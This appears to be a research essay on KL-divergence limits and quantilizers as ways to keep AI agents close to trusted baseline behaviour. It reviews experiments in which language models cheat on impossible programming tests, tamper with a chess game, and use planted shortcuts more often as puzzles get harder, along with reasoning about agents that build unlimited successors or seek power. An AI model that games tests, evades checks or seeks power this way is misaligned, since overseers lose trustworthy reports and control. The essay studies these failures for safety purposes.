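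The language model GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of conversations. It rated the untrained teacher better than the 10-nat teacher in 85% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat teacher in 89%. It rated the 10-nat teacher better than the 20-nat teacher in 82%.

Ten nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence after remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was further from real teachers than from the model that imitated them. They also doubled the length of the conversation without increasing the budget. The average divergence per token fell, but the silence was about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. A low divergence per token is therefore a poor measure of how far a long piece of behaviour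 has departed from the baseline.

The experiment supports the idea that an agent can incur a penalty once for starting a simple habit and almost none for continuing it. It doesn't confirm the whole theory, because Mixtral isn't an ideal Bayesian imitator and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward. Blank turns may also be fairly common in web text, in which case Mixtral's predictions partly reflected its training data and not only its uncertainty.

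### Asking for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of the most plausible hypotheses about the person being imitated. Suppose one hypothesis gives action A a 90% chance and action B 10%, and another gives them 60% and 40%. The imitator then gives A 60% and B 10%. With the remaining 30% probability, it prompts a person for instructions.

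If the set includes the truth about the person, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. An agent that stays within a KL budget of this imitator therefore stays within the same budget of the person, and anything the person would never do keeps a probability of zero. Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The imitator should need help less and less often, because the cubes of its probabilities of asking for help add up to a finite number over all time. The decline can still be slow. For example, if the probability of asking were the number of steps raised to the power −0.4, it would still be 0.4% after a million steps.

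Nobody knew how to build a practical version of the scheme. The ideal version is infeasible to compute, and a handful of neural networks might all overlook the same possibility. The scheme would also hold back an agent whose best ideas would never have occurred to a person.

Practical imitators can also fail in the opposite way. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, trained neural networks to imitate experts at simulated walking and hand movements. The networks became more certain of their predictions away from the experts' data. The KL penalty then became very large whenever the agent departed from the network's bad predictions, which made learning slow and unstable. Rudner and colleagues fixed this with an imitator whose uncertainty grows in unfamiliar situations. That helps an agent learn, but Cohen and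 colleagues expect a capable agent to exploit the extra uncertainty.

### KL penalties since 2025

Both 2024 papers describe training practices that have since changed. Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models were trained with a KL penalty relative to a predictive base model, but by 2026 several prominent developers had dropped the penalty from large parts of their training.

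A post from May 2025, *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base*, used the Outcome Pump to approach the question. Game-playing programs of the 2010s often found absurd ways to score, and language models seemed to do so less. The post reviewed training methods from 1983 to 2024 and found a trend toward limiting how much each update changes the probabilities of actions. With such a limit, a model that learns that carrying grandma out of the front door is good shouldn't start blowing up buildings, unless something similar has worked for it before.

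But most of those methods limit the distance from a recent version of the model, not from a fixed starting point. If each update can make an action 20% more likely, a hundred updates can make it 80 million times as likely. The better protection is that a model can only learn from actions it tries, and it will almost never try a one-in-a-billion action. The post noted that designers would really want to limit changes in outcomes, which a limit on actions doesn't do directly. One commenter thought that the KL penalty works mostly sentence by sentence. It keeps the text sounding natural, but a model can still write beautiful paragraphs that lead naturally to cheating. The silent teacher is a similar case, though it doesn't involve well-written paragraphs.

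The penalty is still standard when the reward comes from a learned model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it as a typical part of RLHF, because a model that maximizes only a learned reward may exploit errors in that reward. For image generators, *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) found that large divergences usually accompanied severe reward hacking, and that a stronger penalty slowed training but generally produced better-looking pictures.

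Training for mathematics and programming has moved away from the KL penalty, because a program can check the answers. *DAPO* (2025) gave a model one point for a correct final answer and took one away for a wrong one. It dropped the KL term on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started. The *GLM-5* report (2026) describes removing the term from its reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement". According to *Lecture 10* of Lambert's course on training language models, the recipes for the Kimi models from K2 to K3 also have no penalty and no reference model. Lambert's explanation is that checkable rewards are much less prone to over-optimization.

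A reward that can only be plus or minus one has no tail, so catastrophic Goodhart can't occur. But a model may still find an unintended way to get a reward of plus one, which is the danger in the silent teacher.

Researchers disagree about what removing the penalty does to performance:

- *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) found little difference in accuracy with a model of 1.7 billion parameters.
- *APO* (2025), which trained models on images and text, found faster gains in reasoning without the penalty, followed by a decline as the model forgot what it had known. With the penalty, the model improved more slowly but steadily and did better on general tests.
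- In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training easily collapsed without the penalty, and a coefficient of only 0.0001 prevented this. The model still learned to cheat, by leaving its reasoning section blank. When the researchers rewarded length, it added more blank sections.
- Lambert reports that a small penalty made collapses less severe in training for an agent that works in a computer terminal, but it also lowered the reward, so the final recipe left it out.

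In these studies, the penalty mainly prevents training collapse and forgetting. None shows the penalty blocking an unintended route to the goal, and a coefficient of 0.0001 would do little to discourage one.

Some developers keep the penalty but change the reference model during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model being trained, so that the model can keep improving. *Features as Rewards* (2026) does this every 192 steps in a run of 360. If the model reached its best trade-off before each replacement, the multipliers from each stage would multiply together, and ten stages would have the same effect as one stage with a tenth of the penalty. A moving reference therefore slows the model's drift from its starting point but doesn't limit how far it eventually goes.

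Lambert thinks attention has shifted to a different kind of drift. Developers often generate a model's attempts with one program and train it with another, and small differences between the programs can destabilize training, especially in long tasks. GLM-5's training excludes any token whose probabilities under the two programs differ by more than a factor of two. This cap compares two versions of the current model and has no connection to trusted behaviour.

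Even without a penalty, a model may stay fairly close to its starting point. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026) found that when a new task has many solutions, reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts tends towards those with the least KL divergence from the original model. This probably partly explains why developers could drop the penalty without ruining their models. But the tendency only selects among policies that solve the task. If the reward is pass or fail, the closest policy that always passes is the original model conditioned on passing. Passing by cheating would then keep its original odds relative to passing honestly, and on a hard enough test those odds may favour cheating.

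## Whether the limit should rise with the difficulty of the goal

A limit that barely hinders an agent when its goals are easy may prevent it from achieving a hard one, and the people in charge then have to decide whether to loosen the limit.

### What certainty costs in safety

Suppose that a goal has a baseline chance of p and a disaster has a baseline chance of b. A cap of k stops the agent from making any event more than k times as likely as before. Then:

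chance of success ≤ k × p

chance of disaster ≤ k × b

Success can be certain only if k is at least 1/p. Putting that value into the second line gives:

bound on disaster when success is certain = b/p

Let b be one in a million. If p is 1%, the agent needs a cap of 100, and the disaster's probability can't exceed one in 10,000. If p is one in a billion, the agent needs a cap of a billion, and the bound on the disaster's probability is 1,000. Since no probability exceeds 1, that bound rules nothing out, and the same is true whenever the goal is at least as improbable as the disaster.

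Designers can also start from the risk they will accept. If the chance of the disaster must be at most t, the cap can be no higher than t/b, and the agent can guarantee only goals with a baseline chance of at least b/t. If t is one in 1,000 and b is still one in a million, the cap is 1,000 and the goal's baseline chance must be at least one in 1,000. To guarantee a harder goal, designers would have to accept more risk or find a baseline in which the disaster is rarer.

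### The share of successes that are disasters

The bound b/p describes the worst case, in which the agent uses all its influence to cause the disaster. If the agent instead makes success certain by conditioning on it, the chance of disaster is s, the share of baseline successes that were disastrous. This share can never exceed b/p, and it can be far below it.

Thirty heads in a row has a baseline chance of about one in a billion. If the building has a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing during the tosses, b/p is about 1,000, and the bound rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. But the collapse is independent of the coins, so conditioning on thirty heads leaves its chance at one in a million. By contrast, explosions account for 999 of every 1,000 successes at the five-second wish.

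Changing the cap doesn't change s. If the agent treats all successes alike, raising the cap tenfold gives ten times as many successes, and ten times as many disasters among them, until success is certain. Someone who knew s would therefore choose to pursue the goal either at full strength or not at all. If a good success is worth one point and a disaster is worth minus 100, the goal is worth pursuing only when s is below about 1%.

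An intermediate cap makes sense for designers who don't know s and won't accept more than a certain risk, whatever s turns out to be. Designers are usually in that position when the goal is hard. Firefighters can count how many of thousands of past rescues went badly, but nobody has a record of past successes at something with a one-in-a-billion chance. So the bound stops being useful at about the same level of difficulty where designers run out of the experience they might have used instead.

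### Keeping the limit, raising it, or trying again

This table compares a fixed cap of 100 with one that rises to 1/p, when the disaster has a baseline chance of one in a million:

| Goal's baseline chance | Highest chance of success with a cap of 100 | Bound on disaster with a cap of 100 | Bound on disaster if the cap rises until success is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Certain | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
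| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | None |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | None |

Even with a fixed cap, an agent can do harm by attempting a goal it will almost certainly fail to reach. In the bottom row, the agent reaches its goal at most once in ten million attempts and may cause the disaster once in 10,000. It would be better for an agent with a fixed cap to decline such a goal than to attempt it.

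People whose agent fails will also be tempted to run it again. If a goal has a baseline chance of one in 10,000, a cap of 100 lets the agent succeed in at most one run in 100. At that rate, a user who reruns it until it succeeds will need about 100 runs on average. Each run carries a disaster risk of up to one in 10,000, so the total risk is up to 1%, the same bound as for a single run with a cap of 10,000. In general, with a cap of k and baseline chances of p for the goal and b for the disaster, the user needs at least 1/(kp) runs on average, each with a disaster risk of up to kb. If the user needs only that minimum, the bound on the total risk is b/p, whatever the cap is.

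A cap on each run therefore doesn't protect a persistent user, although it slows them down and gives them time to notice that something is going wrong. To limit the total risk, designers would also have to limit the number of runs. In this example, a total risk limit of one in 1,000 would allow ten runs.

### Dividing the goal into parts

People usually achieve difficult things in stages, and an agent could do the same. Suppose a goal has ten parts, and each has a one-in-ten chance of happening once the earlier ones have. The whole goal then has a baseline chance of one in ten billion. With a cap of 10 on each part, the agent could still make every part certain, which would raise the chance of the whole goal by a factor of ten billion.

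The same multiplication can make a gradual disaster much more likely. If the disaster also needs ten steps, one in each part and each with a one-in-ten chance, the agent could make it certain without ever exceeding the cap. But if a sudden accident, such as an explosion, has a one-in-a-million chance in each part, the cap limits it to one in 100,000 per part, or about one in 10,000 overall. Dividing the goal therefore protects people from sudden accidents much better than a single cap of ten billion would, but it doesn't protect them from a harmful plan that advances one step at a time.

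Designers could instead apply one cap of 10 to the whole sequence. Splitting it equally would multiply each step's chance by only 1.26, raising it from 10% to about 13%. The whole goal would still have a chance of only one in a billion.

Checks between the parts can limit this risk if they can stop the work. Suppose an inspector looks at the results after each part and halts anything heading for disaster. If the inspector misses one bad case in ten, each part makes the gradual disaster ten times likelier and each check makes it ten times less likely, so its chance stays at one in ten billion. If the inspector misses half, the chance grows fivefold per part and ends up at about one in 1,000. This assumes that each check is equally likely to catch the problem, even if earlier checks missed it. If a harmful plan looks just like a good one until the last part, the first nine checks can't detect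 it.

Yudkowsky has suggested something similar for AI. In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, he said he was writing a list of principles for a limited AI that does a single task without destroying the world. (Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.) The list appears in *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, which is part of a work of fiction. Researchers in an imaginary world called dath ilan work out how they would build such an AI in an emergency, although they think building one "just in case" would be unwise.

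One of their principles is to give each stage of a task to a separate copy of the AI, which considers nothing beyond the end of that stage. A copy working on the third stage would have no reason to prepare anything for the ninth. Another principle is to have a separate component answer yes-or-no safety questions, such as whether a one-day plan will have effects over the next year. The part of the AI that writes plans never uses the answers to improve its plans.

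The reason for that separation is clearer with numbers. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 plans for a hard task are harmful, and that the safety component passes the good plan and 1% of the harmful ones. If the AI draws one plan and stops at any objection, people get an objection 98.9% of the time and a harmful plan about 1% of the time. If it instead keeps drawing until a plan passes, the check becomes one more condition for it to satisfy, and about 91% of the plans people receive will be harmful.

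### Building something stronger

An agent might also get past its limit by making or finding another agent that doesn't have one. In a comment on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a reader named Eric argued that anyone who developed an Outcome Pump would have made its controls safe during development, as manufacturers do with other products. Yudkowsky replied that pumps could wish for stronger pumps. He thought trial and error couldn't keep up, because controls that worked on a device less powerful than its user might not work on a more powerful one. He thought the same loss of control had already happened when natural selection produced humans.

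Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, made a related argument in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). His satisficer only needs its expected score to reach a target. If the target is nine paperclips, it can stop when it is 90% sure it has made ten. But a maximizer with the same goal would do at least as well on average. If carrying out its plan is complicated and rewriting its own code is simple, the satisficer's easiest way to reach the target may be to turn itself into a maximizer.

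A commenter, BruceyB, gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself as a maximizer. Sally needs an expected nine paperclips and is about to go on a game show. If she loses a coin toss there, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she gets ten if she refuses. As a satisficer, she would accept the nine, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5, which is below her target. She therefore rewrites herself as a maximizer, who would hold out for ten, and this raises her expected total to exactly nine.

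Other commenters pointed out that Sally could instead commit to a strategy in advance and refuse the nine without changing what kind of agent she is. She would behave like a maximizer in this one game, but she could still choose by some other rule when several strategies met her target. One commenter suggested that a satisficer might avoid taking over the world because the attempt would provoke resistance, and modest requests would be more likely to succeed.

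Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers unless some very well-designed rule stops them from turning themselves into maximizers. But his argument shows only that becoming a maximizer is one adequate option, and a satisficer has no reason to prefer it to the others. A satisficer that leaves its own code alone might still build a maximizer. One commenter considered this the real problem, since the new maximizer might keep gathering resources after the satisficer was satisfied.

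Whether a limited agent builds a stronger one depends mainly on how likely that was under the baseline. Suppose one plan in a million builds a successor with no limit, which always reaches the goal. If ordinary plans reach the goal 30% of the time, a satisficer that draws plans until one is good enough will build the successor about once in 300,000 uses. If ordinary plans reach it one time in a billion, the satisficer will build the successor 999 times out of 1,000.

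A cap of 100 limits the chance of the one-in-a-million successor to one in 10,000. But if the cap rises with the difficulty of the goal, it eventually reaches a million, and the agent can then be certain to build a successor with no cap. The cap therefore has to stay far below the level at which a successor becomes likely, even if the goal seems to require a higher one.

The share of baseline plans that involve a successor may be much higher than one in a million. Firefighters almost never build an AI to put out a fire, but an engineer at an AI company might train a more capable model in an ordinary week. If 1% of baseline plans involve a stronger agent, a cap of 100 gives no protection from one. The share also changes over time. Inventing a powerful agent may be very difficult, but once one is on the market, using it may take a single line of code, and ordinary people will start to include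 it in their plans.

The dath ilan list also has a principle for this problem, that everything the AI designs should have its own off-switch. In its example, an off-switch on an enchanted broom filling a cauldron is little use if the broom has already brought other brooms to life without one. Designers could likewise require any successor to have the same cap, but they would then have to count the influence of all the agents together. If an agent with a cap of 10 builds another that uses its own factor of 10 on the same goal, together they can reach a factor of 100.

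### Whether most goals favour power

A small baseline chance of building a successor would be less reassuring if nearly every goal gave agents a reason to become more powerful. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved a result of this kind that doesn't require the agent to be a maximizer.

The simplest example is from the game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 points in some order. There are six possible orders, and death is the best outcome in only two of them. If the order is chosen at random, a maximizer stays alive two times out of three, because staying alive leaves more outcomes open.

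The general theorem covers any way of making decisions that is "retargetable". Roughly, this means that for each setting that leads the agent to choose the smaller set of outcomes, swapping the values around gives n different settings that lead it to choose the larger set. At least n times as many settings favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the proportion favouring the larger set rises with the amount of power at stake. For example, if going right led to 99 different outcomes, death would rank first in only one in 100 possible orderings of the outcomes.

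The theorem applies even to an agent that picks an outcome at random, since two of Pac-Man's three outcomes involve staying alive. So "seeking power" here can mean just ending up in the larger set of outcomes. Turner's post about the research, also called *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, lists satisficers and "quantilizing with a uniform prior over plans" among the cases it covers.

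The uniform prior matters because it gives every plan the same baseline probability, so if most plans involve gaining power, the baseline already favours power. A baseline of human behaviour need not. For example, a bad Pac-Man player might run into the ghost 98% of the time and reach the cherry and the apple 1% of the time each. A quantilizer with this player as its baseline and a cap of 2 will run into the ghost at least 96% of the time, however many points the fruit is worth. Swapping the values of the outcomes can't change that, so this quantilizer isn't retargetable in Turner and Tadepalli's sense. The cap keeps it from surviving most of the time, but the same cap would also keep a quantilizer based on human behaviour from taking over a power grid, if people almost never do that.

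J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* questions whether most goals give an agent reason to seek power. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals call for the same means, such as survival and resources. Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few people try to become one, because it would take too much time and they would probably fail. Similarly, an AI that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to improve its own mind first, since that would delay the delivery.

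To test the idea, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires and asks which options it is more likely to choose than chance would suggest. The agent tends to favour options that leave less to chance, options that preserve its present desires, and options that give it more choices later. Gallow finds no general tendency towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources, and concludes that the results at best weakly support the claim that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

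This is a good reply to the claim that almost any goal leads to a struggle for power, but it is less reassuring about very hard goals. The milk example works because the shop is nearby and the direct route is quick. If the direct route almost always fails, an agent loses little by becoming more powerful first. A preference for leaving less to chance also matters more when chance is the main obstacle.

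Kwa modelled this effect in *The murderous shortcut* (2024) with a toy game in which an AI builds a Lego tower. As the task gets longer, the AI becomes more likely to take an undesired action that increases its power. Kwa also noted that a quantilizer isn't enough for safety if most plans that would succeed are unsafe.

A simpler calculation, with invented figures, gives a similar result. Suppose that each step of a task works 90% of the time, and that the agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of taking a shortcut at the start that makes every step certain. The honest route completes a ten-step task about 35% of the time, so it produces about 350 times as many successes as the shortcut. At 66 steps the two produce about the same number. At 130 steps the shortcut accounts for 99.9% of successes.

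Kwa considered using training to make the agent averse to unsafe actions, even if its long-term goal remained unsafe. In this example, an aversion that made the shortcut 1,000 times rarer would move the break-even point from 66 steps to 131. Another thousandfold reduction would add about 66 more steps. The aversion has to grow exponentially with the length of the task to keep the odds the same.

### Stopping and reporting

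If raising the limit and keeping it are both unsatisfactory, the agent can refuse the goal and explain why. The dath ilan list includes a similar principle. The AI should score outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1 and ignore possibilities below some minimum probability, such as one in a million. If such a possibility still seems important enough to affect its plan, the AI should "throw an exception", a programmer's term for stopping and reporting an error.

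With both rules in place, an event below the minimum can change a plan's expected score by at most a millionth of a point. If a plan depends on such an event, the AI's reasoning has probably gone wrong. One example on the list is an AI that wonders whether hostile aliens have built its surroundings and will punish it unless it manipulates its operators. Without these rules, a tiny chance of an enormous punishment could dominate that AI's decisions.

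This rule limits what the AI takes into account but doesn't limit how much it can change the world. An AI could follow the rule and still make a one-in-a-billion outcome certain, using a plan in which it expected every step to work. To prevent that, the AI would also have to consider how likely the outcome was without its help.

The earlier formulas suggest that the two ideas can be combined by letting the cap rise to 1/p as goals get harder, but no higher than t/b, the level at which the disaster's probability reaches the highest acceptable risk. If a goal needs a higher cap, the agent stops and reports that the goal is too improbable. If the disaster has a baseline chance of one in a million and the highest acceptable risk is one in 1,000, the agent would pursue any goal with a baseline chance of at least one in 1,000 and decline the rest. The list makes a similar allowance for difficulty.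 It says the AI should prefer unsurprising solutions, but not the least surprising one, especially for a strange task that ought to have a slightly strange solution.

The agent would need to estimate the goal's baseline chance. It could draw 3,000 plans from the baseline and count how many would work. If none would, it could be about 95% confident that the chance was below one in 1,000. But it would have to judge the plans very reliably without carrying them out. If it wrongly approved 1% of bad plans, it would count about 30 successes even if no plan would work, and it would go ahead.

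The agent also mustn't have a reason to bias the estimate. It will do better by exaggerating its chances if it counts a report as a failure, and it may give up whenever a task is slightly difficult if it counts a report as a success. Leaving the estimate to a separate component, as the list proposes for safety questions, would avoid the most obvious form of this problem.

It also matters how certain the agent tries to be. The list recommends telling it that a 99.9% chance of a full cauldron is just as good as 99.99%. The extra certainty barely changes the factor by which the agent multiplies the chance of success, but it requires the agent to guard against failures that occur less than once in 1,000 attempts, which might include its owner switching it off.

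A report is useful partly because people can respond by making the goal easier. Suppose the agent declines to rescue someone from a building because the baseline chance of rescue is one in 10,000. If a neighbour fetches a ladder, raising the chance to one in 100, the cap needed for certainty falls from 10,000 to 100, and the bound on the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster falls from 1% to 0.01%.

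## Whether harder goals lead AI systems to unexpected routes

The 66-step task example implies that shortcuts will make up a larger share of an agent's successes as the honest route becomes less likely to work. Several research groups have run relevant experiments on language models since 2025.

In that example, the agent took the shortcut equally often on short and long tasks, so the share grew without any change in the agent's behaviour. A more worrying possibility is that an AI system also takes the shortcut more often when honest work is likely to fail. To detect that, researchers have to compare the same system on easier and harder tasks with the same shortcut available.

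### Tasks with no honest solution

Many experiments make honest success impossible. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) points out that any success reported in such experiments must come from a shortcut.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, made such tasks from two existing collections of programming problems. Each problem has a written specification and tests that check the program. They changed the tests to contradict the specification, either by altering one expected answer or by adding a test that required a second, incompatible answer. They told the model to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. A model that passed every test had therefore violated its instructions.

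One study tested eight models on 349 problems from large software projects and 103 self-contained puzzles. On the software projects, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks with one altered answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It cheated on 2.9% of the puzzles with one altered answer.

These figures show that GPT-5 often took a forbidden route when no permitted one existed. They don't measure how much of this happened because the tasks were impossible, since a model might also cheat on tasks it could do honestly. Zhong and colleagues found some cheating on the original, solvable problems, where cheating is much harder to count.

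In a 2025 experiment by Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues, language models played chess against a much stronger engine and had access to the game's code. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) cites the experiment as a case of models tampering with the game rather than losing. This fits the prediction that harder goals lead AI systems to unexpected routes, but measuring the effect of difficulty would also require knowing how often the same models tamper when they can win without tampering.

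Ozer and Nti ran their own test on newer models in September and October 2026. They wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with four tests that agreed with the specification and one that contradicted it. Each model made 120 attempts:

| Model | Attempts in which it cheated | Share of those in which it clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | – |
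| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 29% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 0% |

The two Claude models reported the faulty test in 238 of their 240 attempts. The other models rarely cheated through misunderstanding, since their reasoning identified the conflict in 97% of the attempts in which they cheated. Asking a model what it would do was a poor guide to its behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol had rejected the shortcut in all 200 hypothetical dilemmas that Ozer and Nti gave it.

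In a smaller experiment, reported in *The Troy Moment*, Ivy Zhang (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash seven impossible repair tasks adapted from ImpossibleBench. No model edited the protected test file in the 46 valid runs without added social pressure or false permission. This result offers limited reassurance because Zhang's main measure counted only such edits. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol also never edited the test file, but it cheated by other means in 103 of 120 attempts.

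### Experiments that vary the difficulty

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, tested the prediction more directly. They had five language models play three puzzles and planted shortcuts among the files the models could open. Software recorded whenever a model used one. Each puzzle had five levels of difficulty. In the word game Wordle, the number of guesses allowed fell from six to two. The Tower of Hanoi went from three disks to seven, and a sliding-tile puzzle went from five scrambling moves to 50.

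In most of the 15 pairings of model and puzzle, the use of shortcuts rose steadily with difficulty. The easy levels serve as a baseline, because they show what the same model does when honest play will probably succeed. The individual figures are rough, since each model played only ten games of each puzzle at each level. A model with a true rate of 50% would usually take the shortcut in two to eight games out of ten. But a rise across most of the pairings is hard to explain by luck.

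Harder puzzles can also take longer, which gives a model more chances to find a shortcut. In the Tower of Hanoi, seven disks need at least 127 moves, compared with seven for three disks. But length wouldn't explain a rise in shortcuts in Wordle, because allowing fewer guesses makes the game harder and shorter.

Zhong and colleagues found what looks like the opposite, with models cheating more often on the impossible version of a programming problem when the original was easier. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared frontier models in eight settings, and impossible versions of easy programming problems were among the settings with the highest rates of specification gaming.

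These results don't contradict Roth and colleagues. Every task was impossible, so the original difficulty made no difference to the chance of honest success, but it could change how hard it was to cheat. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent facing a hard problem may need more time to understand the program even if it is only trying to pass the tests. *Countdown-Code* (2026) offers a similar explanation for finding less cheating on a harder set of programming problems than on an easier one.

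A harder goal can therefore make success less likely by both the honest route and the shortcut. If the chance of success falls from 50% to 5% by the honest route and from 5% to 0.5% by the shortcut, shortcuts account for one success in eleven in both cases. The prediction applies most clearly when the shortcut stays easy while the honest route gets harder. Roth and colleagues also tested the reverse, and found that models used the shortcut less when it was better hidden and Wordle was no harder. Two of the five models used it in every game when the prompt told them where it was, and never when they had to find it themselves.

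Large tasks may be hard to complete honestly and also offer many shortcuts. *SpecBench* (2026) measured reward hacking in long programming tasks and found that the severe cases got worse as tasks got larger. The largest gap on its measure was 21 percentage points for tasks of under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points for those of over 25,000. The paper attributes this less to the difficulty of any one part than to the growing number of parts that have to work together. However, many large tasks showed much smaller gaps, and this kind of comparison can't separate the effect of more shortcuts from the effect of a lower chance of honest success.

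Difficulty also depends on which model is attempting the task. *SpecBench* found that less capable models hacked more, and *EvilGenie* (2025), another programming benchmark, found that hacking generally declined as models solved more of the problems. *EvilGenie* couldn't rule out that the hacking was moving to harder tasks instead of disappearing. If difficulty matters, we should expect such a shift, because a fixed set of problems gets easier as models improve. A falling rate on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence about what a new model will do at the limit of its abilities.

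### Unclear instructions, training and pressure

Some of this behaviour may come from conflicting or unclear instructions. Ozer and Nti told their models to follow the specification, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. They didn't say which mattered more. In *EvilGenie*, all the models hacked far more often on ambiguous problems than on clear ones, although only nine problems were ambiguous. Roth and colleagues' standard prompt for Wordle mentioned the files and didn't forbid opening them, so a model might have treated the answer file as permitted help.

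Ambiguity alone doesn't explain why a model would use the files more on harder levels, since the permission is equally unclear on easy ones. But it may be why the shortcut is an option for the model. A person who would never break an explicit rule may still use a method that might not be allowed once the approved one looks hopeless.

Training is another possible cause. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The training raised the rate of shortcuts by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in programming settings and 43% in the others. All of the models had trained on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, and several developers have dropped the KL penalty from this kind of training.

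This comparison has a baseline, but it varies training, not difficulty. It also partly reflects skill, because some of the untrained models couldn't get far enough in the more complicated settings to use a shortcut. Rewarding models for passing tests could make them take shortcuts everywhere, or make them more likely to do so only when honest work fails. To tell these apart, someone would have to vary the difficulty of solvable tasks for the same model before and after training.

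Pressure has a less consistent effect. When Ozer and Nti's prompt described repeated failure and criticism, cheating rose from 68% to 86% among the three models that cheated in their main experiment. With a threat of shutdown, it was 67%. They found this pattern only after their planned analysis, which combined both kinds of pressure and was inconclusive. Roth and colleagues also found that threats and promises made little difference, and Claude and Gemini took fewer shortcuts under greater stress. So higher stakes probably don't fully explain the effect of difficulty in their puzzles.

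### Clearer rules and permission to stop

If models take shortcuts because no other ending seems acceptable, giving them an acceptable way to fail should reduce the shortcuts. Zhong and colleagues tested this by letting models flag a faulty task for a person, which ended the run immediately. They also compared looser and stricter instructions. Ozer and Nti added a statement to their prompt that the specification took priority over the tests and that reporting a conflict was an acceptable outcome. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's own tests, gives further figures for an instruction not to hack.

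| Change | Model and task | Rate without it | Rate with it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, puzzles with contradictory tests | 92% | 1% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, software projects with contradictory tests | 66% | 54% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Option to flag the task for a person | GPT-5, the same software projects | 54% | 9% | Zhong and colleagues |
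| Option to flag the task for a person | o3, the same software projects | 49% | 12% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Stated priority, with permission to report a conflict | The five models that had cheated | 88% | 0% | Ozer and Nti |
| Instruction not to hack | Claude Mythos Preview, impossible programming tasks | 37.5% | 20.0% | *Reward Hacking* |
| Instruction not to hack | Claude Opus 4.6, impossible tasks on a computer screen | 24.0% | 31.6% | *Reward Hacking* |

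These are all changes from a baseline, and most are large. The strict instructions for the software projects already required GPT-5 to stop if it found a faulty test. But the software kept returning failed attempts and prompting for another, like the user who presses Enter again after the Outcome Pump has harmlessly switched itself off. The option to flag the task let the model leave that loop.

Part of the improvement may come from shorter runs, which leave fewer chances to cheat, but probably only a small part. Allowing several attempts instead of one raised the average cheating rate across all eight models only from 33% to 38%, while GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9%.

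Permission to stop doesn't work equally well for every model, and it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that a similar option greatly reduced shortcuts by models from OpenAI and xAI, but left the rate for other models unchanged or slightly higher. The option worked best in a clerical task where one of several items was missing and the model could skip it. In that task, the rate fell to 7% for Grok and below 3% for every other model. The option worked less well in programming tasks, where using it meant submitting nothing. Models may be more likely to use such an option when it leaves a small gap in their work than when it means failing the whole task.

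Ozer and Nti report the most striking result, no cheating in 280 attempts by seven models. In 279 of them, the model left the faulty test failing and reported the conflict. But the added passage both settled which instruction took priority and made failure acceptable, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. The passage also addressed the exact conflict the researchers had created, whereas people who set hard tasks in ordinary life often don't know where a conflict will arise.

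Explicit prohibitions also reduce exploits without reliably preventing them. Roth and colleagues found that stricter instructions lowered every model's use of shortcuts, but even a direct ban on hacking didn't end it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the particular exploit in each setting. This almost eliminated invalid sales by models given an unreachable quota, but it had less effect in programming. The researchers expected such instructions to work less well outside experiments, where nobody could list every exploit in advance.

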